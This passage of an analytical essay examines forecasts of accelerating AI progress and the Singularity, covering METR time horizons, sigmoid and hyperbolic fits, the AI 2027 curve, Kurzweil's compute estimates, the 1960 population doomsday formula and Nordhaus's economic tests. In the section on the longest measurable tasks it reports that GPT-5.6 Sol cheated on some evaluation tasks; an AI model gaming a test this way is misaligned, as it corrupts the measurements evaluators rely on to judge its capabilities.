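Here t is the length of the task, and METR picks the values of h and β that best match the system's results. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the system's time horizon. The value of β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.86, the system succeeds at 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

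Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for the systems that set records and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire who doesn't know the project could do in that time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to human working time, not to how long a system can work alone. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

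Most of the tasks involve software, and AI does worse on messier work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

### How the doubling time depends on the starting date

When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it compared the trends under the old and new sets. The brackets give 95% intervals.

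| Period | Old set, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the systems from before 2023, so the top right figure combines old estimates with new ones. The change in the estimate for the period since 2023 comes mainly from a few systems. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so changing the tasks made recent progress look noticeably faster.

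Newer figures are almost the same. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, based on data up to April 2026.

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date of the trend gets later. Smooth acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single break. If horizons doubled slowly until 2024 and quickly afterwards, a trend that starts earlier would include more of the slow period.

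Three of the January estimates allow a rough check. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It therefore doubled every 117 days in the first interval and every 113 days in the second, which suggests a nearly constant pace. If the comparison starts instead with GPT-4o (May 2024), which had a horizon of about five minutes, the first doubling time is only 80 days and growth appears to slow. With so few systems, the result depends on which one is chosen as the starting point.

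"Reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, are a plausible cause for a break. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. A new method like this could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also began rising faster in 2024. This somewhat supports a real change, but the two measures may share a flaw. Developers train their systems on the kinds of task that tests reward, and testers choose new tasks with current systems in mind. A change in either practice could alter how fast both measures rise.

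### The case for a curve that levels off

Other researchers doubt that growth is even exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a levelling-off just as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to 15 record-setting systems released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where the absolute rate of growth starts to fall, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's typical error was about five minutes, compared with eighteen for METR's exponential.

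This comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. A ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes, as for a system with a three-hour horizon, so a curve can miss the early systems by large factors and still win the comparison. METR fits its line to logarithms, which penalises an error of a factor of two equally at every horizon length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

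The sigmoid also implies a low ceiling, since its inflection point lies at half its final height. On the old task set, the record-setting systems released just before and after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about twelve hours.

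Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from reasoning, each with its own sigmoid:

h = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic training and June 2026 for reasoning. The model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens. Opus 4.6's twelve-hour time horizon was well above both curves, which is evidence against the forecast pace but not against a later plateau.

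Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally stops. All the components in this proof start growing at once, so the relative growth rate can only fall, but in Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves new methods keep arriving. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will have another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues agree that this cannot be determined from the data. The conference version of their paper, *Position*, has a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract presents the work as a warning about fragile forecasts.

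METR objects to fitting sigmoids on the grounds that growth in time horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the February forecast first among predictions that a trend would flatten right when the forecast was made. It recommends expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has when its cause is unknown. Counting from 2019, that gives the AI trend another seven years, with a 22% chance of a change within two years. But the rule counts from the last change in the trend, so if the pace changed in 2024, it gives only about two more years.

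### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

A time horizon that doubles steadily shows steady progress only if each doubling is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape:

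log-odds of success = a − b·f(log t)

Here a is the ability of one system, while b and the function f are the same for every system. They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check the result, they repeatedly hid about a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden outcomes. Their models scored better than a straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

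The leading systems crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, around the time when horizons began to grow faster, but the flat stretch does not explain the speed-up in METR's published horizons. If ability rose steadily, a correctly estimated horizon would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then slow down. METR's published horizons do not show this jump, because its method fits a straight line through the flat stretch. The logarithms of these horizons rise almost exactly in step with Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so the speed-up appears in the ability scores as well.

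Nguyen and Fithian used release dates only for plotting. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and they did not test for acceleration.

They also found that repeated attempts at the same task add less evidence than they seem to. If attempts were independent, a system would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time, but the observed rate was 83%.

### The AI 2027 curve

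The best-known forecast based on accelerating horizons came from AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group now called the AI Futures Project. The group extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. By the doubling-time criterion, such a curve becomes infinite at a finite date.

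With a first doubling of 131 days, n doublings take

1,310·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) days

The table starts from Opus 4.6's twelve hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doublings | Horizon | Days at a constant doubling time | Days if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 working weeks | 655 | 536 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 1,310 | 853 |
| 20 | 6,300 working years | 2,620 | 1,151 |
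| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 1,310 |

The date depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the projection would reach infinity after 2,620 days. If each took 15% less, it would do so after 873 days.

AI 2027 argued for the shape on the grounds that each doubling of task length demands fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-year one, while going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task might take more. If this is right, Nguyen and Fithian's function f should flatten for long tasks. So far it is close to straight from 30 minutes to the end of the data. Its shape is unknown beyond 30 hours, where the argument is strongest.

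In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that the curve used in these forecasts fitted METR's past data poorly and that its predictions barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. The second objection follows from the formula. Suppose the horizon today were 42 seconds instead of twelve hours, but the next doubling still took 131 days. The horizon would still become infinite on the same date. It would reach six working years just ten months later than if it had started at twelve hours, whereas with a constant doubling time the delay would be 3.6 years.

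A forecast that hardly changes when AI is assumed to be a thousand times less capable is suspect. But this insensitivity does not show that the curve is false, because any growth that reaches infinity this way has the same property.

Two curves can be drawn through the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with a constant doubling time and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares their predictions with METR's estimates for two later systems, in hours.

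| System | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 5.0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 (5–66) | 7.7 | 25 |

METR's estimates are nearer to the constant curve, but its intervals include both predictions. If both curves start from GPT-4o instead, the accelerating curve gives 44 hours for Opus 4.5, far outside the interval, and the constant curve gives 10.6 hours. For the period up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. These results do not rule out acceleration, but they can be explained without it.

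In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted a few mistakes, rejected most of the criticisms, denied that the problems made the model a bad one, and announced a replacement.

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) AI needs to become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model still uses time horizons to set this requirement, but it does not simply project them forward by date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

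By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the people who use it. Its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts sharply, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The group's current case for acceleration therefore depends much less on the shape of METR's curve than the case in *AI 2027* did. An estimate of research speed is closer to the feedback in question, but an estimate from one laboratory cannot show how the growth rate will change as AI improves.

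### The longest measurable tasks

METR's tasks are too short to settle the matter with newer systems. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. People have been timed completing only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying of the result for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR (2026) had already warned in January that many people overstate the precision of its horizons.

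In March, METR (2026) reported how much its own choices affected the results. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that had raised the horizons of recent systems by up to a quarter. It also tried counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the system's record, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

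Errors in the task lengths matter too. METR's rough correction for them reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.6. With a doubling every 131 days, that is less than three months of progress, so it hardly affects the long-term trend. But the correction makes little difference to systems older than Opus 4.5, so it lowers the recent points that are needed to tell whether growth is accelerating.

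By June the problem had become much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and METR (2026) got very different horizons depending on how it treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Compared with Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon in February, they could mean that growth had stopped, that the horizon was doubling every eight weeks, or that it was doubling every month.

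### When an infinite horizon is not infinite ability

Even with unlimited tasks, an infinite time horizon could be a coordinate singularity, which is an artifact of the measure used. A machine that makes no errors, for example, has an infinite time between errors. Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system does the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability, however long they are. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work. Other systems could be far better at the same kinds of task, solving harder problems with less computing power.

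A system's 50% horizon can become infinite even when the system is far from perfectly reliable. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of making a fatal mistake in the first hour of a task, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and half as much in each later hour, because it understands the work better as it proceeds. Its chance of finishing never falls below 65%, even on a task of a thousand hours. Its 50% horizon is therefore infinite, although it fails about a third of long tasks and its 80% horizon is only one hour.

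A time horizon can become infinite even more easily when AI is compared with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks that an AI completes as reliably as a person, instead of using a fixed success rate. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this measure, the horizon becomes infinite once the AI matches people at every length, even if both usually fail the longest tasks. The post finds little support so far for AI 2027's type of curve on METR's measure, but more on this one.

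AI 2027's curve could therefore be right about the horizon and still be weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that the horizon measures the length of tasks a system can handle, not its speed. He thinks even an infinite horizon is unlikely to make generation times fall rapidly, which a true singularity would require. A system could handle tasks of any length and still need months to train its successor.

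## How dates for the Singularity are derived from growth curves and checked

To date the Singularity from a growth curve, a forecaster must fit the curve, choose a threshold on it, and argue that crossing the threshold would bring it about. That argument can fail even if the curve is right, since reaching an infinite time horizon, for example, might not bring the Singularity. Each step adds error, and nobody can tell from the date alone which error is largest.

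### Kurzweil's dates for one brain and for all brains

Kurzweil's curve is the formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines, and his thresholds are amounts of computing that he considers equal to human brains. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain. The total for ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, is 2 × 10^26. On the curve, $1,000 buys enough computing to match one brain around 2023 and the human race around 2049. One cent buys the same amounts around 2037 and 2059.

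*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* lowers the estimate for one brain to 10^16, which moves each date by less than a year. It also mentions 10^19, the computing needed to simulate every neuron and connection in more detail, but gives no dates for it. On the curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2032, three years after Kurzweil expects AI to match people.

Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several powers of ten in the brain estimate would shift his dates by relatively few years. The table tests this with 3 × 10^13 and 10^25, which Kendiukhov quotes as the lowest and highest published estimates. It also shows what happens if computing power per dollar keeps growing at its 2000 pace of 78% a year, compounded, instead of speeding up.

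| Calculations per second in one brain | One brain for $1,000, Kurzweil's curve | One brain, constant growth rate | All brains for $1,000, Kurzweil's curve | All brains, constant growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 2015 | 2016 | 2043 | 2056 |
| 10^14 | 2017 | 2018 | 2044 | 2058 |
| 10^16 | 2023 | 2026 | 2049 | 2066 |
| 10^18 | 2029 | 2034 | 2053 | 2075 |
| 10^19 | 2032 | 2038 | 2055 | 2079 |
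| 10^25 | 2046 | 2062 | 2066 | 2103 |

Kurzweil is right that moderate errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity change his dates little. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date for one brain moves by about six years and the date for all brains by four or five. But published estimates differ by more than eleven powers of ten, which is enough to move the date for one brain by three decades.

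The rising growth rate brings the date for one brain forward by only three years but the date for all brains forward by 17, so the later forecast depends much more on Kurzweil's second statement.

Both columns also assume that hardware kept up with the curve until 2000 and has grown at least as fast since. Suppose instead that we start from the best graphics-card figure for 2023 and that price-performance doubles every 16 months, the pace in Kurzweil's 2024 book. Then $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined by around 2072. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, which is in the middle of recent estimates, the date is about 2115.

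### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

Kurzweil distinguishes the Singularity from both of these thresholds. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he dates it to 2045, when he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation. In it, the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, or a billion times $1,000. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys at least 10^17 calculations per second, so each year's new hardware can perform 10^26, as many as all living human brains. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26, so a year's new hardware can perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all human brains.

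These levels don't match Kurzweil's own formula. The fitted curve reaches 10^17 around 2026, not 2032, and 10^26 around 2049, not 2045. To get from the first level to the second between 2032 and 2045, price-performance would have to double every five months, but the curve's doubling time in 2040 is nine months. By the formula, the hardware produced in 2045 with a trillion dollars of spending would be about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains, not a billion times.

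The choice of a billion as the multiple affects the date more than this mismatch does. The next table shows when a year's new hardware would reach various multiples of the computing power of all human brains, with spending still at a trillion dollars a year.

| Multiple of all human brains | Kurzweil's curve | Constant growth rate since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 | 2030 |
| 1,000 | 2034 | 2042 |
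| 1 million | 2042 | 2054 |
| 1 billion | 2049 | 2066 |

Kurzweil's reason for waiting is that the changes of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why doubling the world's thinking capacity every year would not already be a profound disruption. A billion might serve as an upper limit, a level by which something drastic should surely have happened, but nothing in the calculation singles it out. (AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares a year's production of hardware with the total stock of human brains. This matters little if computers last only a few years.)

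Kurzweil still dates human-level AI to 2029 and the Singularity to 2045, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, but he has changed the gain in intelligence he expects. Penguin, his publisher, describes the Singularity in the 2024 book as people connecting their brains directly to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. That multiplies each person's intelligence, whereas his earlier figure was a billion times everyone's intelligence combined.

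### Whether crossing a threshold brings the event

Kurzweil agrees that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expects the software to come from studying the brain, because he found that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts objects that he never works out how many such doublings the software needs, so he can't show that it will be ready when the hardware is.

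Supercomputers have already crossed the first threshold. Kendiukhov noted in 2020 that Summit, an American supercomputer, could perform about 10^17 calculations per second. That is five times Kurzweil's higher estimate for a brain, yet Summit was not an artificial mind. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, who allowed until 2029 for the software, but it shows that knowing when hardware will match the brain isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

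Kendiukhov also used Summit to calculate, only as an illustration, when computers' ability would become infinite. He assumed that a human brain performs 10^19 calculations per second, the median of the published estimates, and that computers double their speed every 18 months. Computers then match a brain after ten years and take over their own improvement, and their ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later, around 2032. With the highest brain estimate, the same model gives 2062. With the lowest, computers would have matched a brain around 2002 and reached infinity around 2005. Since this did not happen, either that estimate or the assumption that raw speed is enough must be wrong.

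In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubts that human intelligence is a threshold for anything. He points out that people differ greatly in intelligence, and that forecasters seldom say whether a machine must surpass an average person or the cleverest one. He also separates skill at a task from skill at improving oneself, since a program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby learn to design better learning programs. Successive improvements may also shrink. If the first raises intelligence by half its starting level and each later one adds half as much as the one before, intelligence never exceeds double its starting level.

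Walsh added that deep learning had not improved itself, which was true in 2016 but is out of date now that AI does part of the work of AI research. His doubt about the threshold is better supported than it was then, because AI began to speed up research well before it could do everything a researcher does. If the feedback grows gradually, it may not start at any particular level.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

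A hyperbola needs no separate threshold because its infinity supplies the date. Von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted world population to

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. They gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way and calculated that earlier observers could have used the same formula with growing precision. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

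The formula gives a population of 96 billion for the start of 2025, when the actual population was about eight billion. Moving the date of infinite population to the end of the error range, with the other constants unchanged, still gives 25 billion. The stated error assumed the formula was right and measured how precisely the data fixed the date, so it did not account for the possibility that the formula might stop working.

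The table compares the formula with the years in which population passed each billion, as listed in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The 2023 figure comes from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). Each growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth rate | Formula's growth rate |
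|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 54 | 1.2% | 8.6% |

The table also shows why population fell behind the formula about twenty years after the rate of population growth had stopped rising. In the 1960s, population had grown faster than the formula predicted, and it took years to lose this lead. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still had population ahead of the formula in 1994. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, when the formula's growth rate had overtaken the real one.

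The formula was based on the assumption that more people would cooperate better, control their environment better and so multiply faster. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a feedback loop between population and technology, which broke when population growth slowed and fewer additional people became researchers. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The formula's creators had proposed halving the birth rate to prevent the doomsday they predicted, but they expected this to need deliberate control.

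Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, recalls early critics' objection that population cannot double in less than nine months. This limit rules out an infinite population, but it would have been a poor guide to when the growth would end. The formula's doubling time does not fall below nine months until the spring of 2025, when the predicted population is about 120 billion, and actual growth had departed from the formula half a century earlier.

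A more exact version of the feedback does not necessarily remove the infinity either. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from an equation in which each person's contribution to growth is proportional to e^(KN), with K positive. When KN is small, e^(KN) is close to 1 + KN, and the solution is close to von Foerster's. As N becomes large, the approximation fails because e^(KN) is much larger than 1 + KN, so the full equation reaches infinity even sooner. Population stays finite only if K changes.

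Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his time for lasting ones. Someone extending Neolithic trends from 200 BCE, for example, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Yakovenko's refit supports the idea that such trends belong to particular periods. Plotting 1/N against time turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero at the infinity. Yakovenko finds such a line from about 1700 to 2000, heading for 2030. Before 1700, population followed a different and much slower curve. After 2000, the points rise above the line, and he replaces it with

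N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 2.63 × 10^11. This curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. It is a risky forecast, because population needed to grow by only 2% after 2023 to pass the peak, which takes two years at the average pace since 1999. The United Nations, by contrast, expects about ten billion people in 2100.

### Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052

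Johansen and Sornette looked for the same infinity in world population, world output and stock-market indices. They concluded that population and the economy were heading for a singularity, and so an abrupt change of regime, in 2052, give or take ten years.

Their separate fits varied more than this range suggests. A simple power law gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index of US shares, and 2067 for the S&P index. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. The best such fit for population gave 2056, and another gave 2079. A more flexible formula, fitted to the Dow from 1790, gave 2053.

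The ten-year margin comes from refitting the population formula to eight slightly different sets of data. It excludes one set, ending in 1970, whose result differed significantly from the others. It also doesn't account for the choice of formula, which moved the date by two decades.

The agreement with the Dow is weaker evidence than it looks. Many sets of constants fitted the index about equally well, so Johansen and Sornette kept only fits whose constants resembled those found before earlier market crashes. Most fits failed this check, leaving five.

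Even for a simple hyperbola, a larger exponent can compensate for a later date. Yakovenko reports that when Johansen and Sornette set the date at which population becomes infinite to 2030, 2040 and 2050, the exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three curves capture the recent acceleration. Yakovenko could rule out the two later dates only by using population figures from after 2000 and assuming his own formula for the slowdown.

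Johansen and Sornette gave intermediate values that can be checked. Under their formula, the Dow would rise from about 11,000 at the start of 2000 to between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020, and to 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. It would then have had to multiply by 2.5 in about two years to reach 100,000 on time.

Steady growth of 6% a year from 11,000 reaches 36,000 in 2020, 40,000 in 2022 and 100,000 in 2038. The dates for 36,000 and 40,000 were also too early, but they were closer than the accelerating formula's.

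They also addressed the slowdown in population growth since 1970, arguing that friction and the finite size of the Earth round off any real singularity, and that eighty years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. The argument is reasonable in physics, but it makes the forecast hard to refute, because acceleration is taken to point to a singularity and deceleration to mean that the transition has begun.

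### Dates from lists of milestones

Some forecasters use the gaps between major events instead of a measured quantity. Kurzweil's list of events begins with primitive cells, which took billions of years to evolve, and continues through the Cambrian explosion, early humans, stone tools and the wheel to the World Wide Web. He wrote in 2001 that the nineteenth century brought more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more than the nineteenth.

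In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones by different authors, so that the choice of events would not be his alone. One axis showed how long ago each event happened and the other showed the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line.

A straight line of this kind can also come from the way people remember history. Suppose one important event happened every year for the past thousand years, and a historian includes an event from t years ago with probability 1/t. The list will contain two or three events from the last ten years, about two from the 90 years before that, and about two from the 900 before those. The gaps between listed events shrink steadily towards the present, although the actual events were evenly spaced. Combining fifteen lists does not remove this bias if everyone who compiled them knows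 more about recent times.

Comparing lists written at different times would show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory. If memory is the cause, events should crowd towards 1900 in a list written in 1900 and towards 2000 in one written in 2000. If history is accelerating towards a fixed date, the events in both lists should converge on that date.

The chart is too coarse to date the Singularity. Measuring from 2045 instead of 2000 changes the age of a 10,000-year-old event by less than half a percent, which is too little to see. Only the last few milestones could distinguish the two dates, and their lasting importance is the hardest to judge.

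The astronomer Gerald Hawkins derived a date from milestones in his 1983 book *Mindsteps to the Cosmos*. His "mindsteps" are changes in how people understand the universe, and he expected the next in 2021, followed by others in 2045 and 2051. Each gap is a quarter of the one before, so the gaps after 2021 (24 years, 6 years, 1.5 years and so on) add up to 32 years, and the series ends in 2053. The date depends on this ratio, which is based on a handful of past mindsteps that Hawkins chose himself. He also gave no measure for deciding whether a mindstep occurred in 2021.

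The physicist Theodore Modis used lists of milestones to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. Closer milestones must then add more complexity each. But Modis thought that complexity follows a logistic curve, which Sandberg writes as

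dX/dt = r(K − X)X

where K is the ceiling. The absolute rate is highest when X reaches half of K, and Sandberg lists Modis among those who identify the singularity with this turning point. On this reading, change is fastest around the singularity and slower ever after.

Early data can't easily show whether Modis or Kurzweil is right, because logistic growth slows little at first. When X reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its relative growth rate has fallen by only 10%. Later milestones could show who is right, because the gaps between them should soon begin to lengthen if growth is logistic. But people would have to agree on what counts as a milestone.

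### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, instead looked in economic statistics for signs of a singularity, which he defined as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth caused by information technology. He argued that such an acceleration depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour.

A standard model from economics shows why. Suppose computing and software receive a third of all income and everything else receives two-thirds. The ratio of these shares changes in proportion to

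(information/other inputs)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 1.5, a tenfold increase in information raises its share of income to 52%, and a thousandfold increase raises it to 83%. Growth of the whole economy then approaches the growth of information technology. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase cuts the share to 5%, because information becomes abundant and the scarce inputs hold back growth.

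Nordhaus tests for the first pattern. If it holds, productivity growth should speed up, the share of income that goes to owners of capital should rise towards 100%, and the prices of capital goods such as computers should fall faster and faster. Futurism reports that the economy met two of his seven conditions. According to a forum post, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, the version published later, Nordhaus (2021), has six tests. The post reports that productivity growth was slowing instead of accelerating, and that the results implied no singularity before 2100.

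Both versions predate the current AI boom, so the result needs updating. In a 2026 survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity, which suggests that the productivity test would still have failed over the preceding three years. However, the tests respond late, because the feedback begins inside a few AI laboratories, where research could speed up considerably before it changed national productivity or the division of income. Passing most of the tests would therefore be good evidence that a singularity had begun, but failing them is weak evidence about the next few years.

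### What would make a forecast testable

Kurzweil gives no way to measure whether unenhanced people can still follow technical progress, so people in 2045 could disagree about whether the Singularity had happened even if they had the same evidence. The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" is easier to check because it is defined by whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI.

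Kurzweil's hardware forecast is much better in this respect because it has a stated measure, calculations per second for $1,000, and a predicted value for every year. To test whether growth is accelerating, we also need a rival curve and an error range. Suppose the rival is growth that stays at its 2000 rate, and measurements may be wrong by a factor of three. The two curves differ by less than this until about 2017, so earlier data could not have favoured one over the other. By 2023, the most favourable graphics-card figure was a factor of 13 below Kurzweil's curve but only a factor of 1.7 below the rival, so the accelerating forecast fails on that figure and the constant one passes. Both fail on the less favourable figures for 32-bit arithmetic.

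An error range for the date of the Singularity must include uncertainty about both the threshold and the growth curve. Suppose one brain performs between 10^14 and 10^19 calculations per second, and the Singularity requires each year's new hardware to have between a million and a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. The date then falls between 2037 and 2079, depending on these values and on whether growth follows Kurzweil's curve or stays at the curve's rate for 2000. This range assumes that the software is ready on time and that spending on computing reaches a trillion dollars a year.
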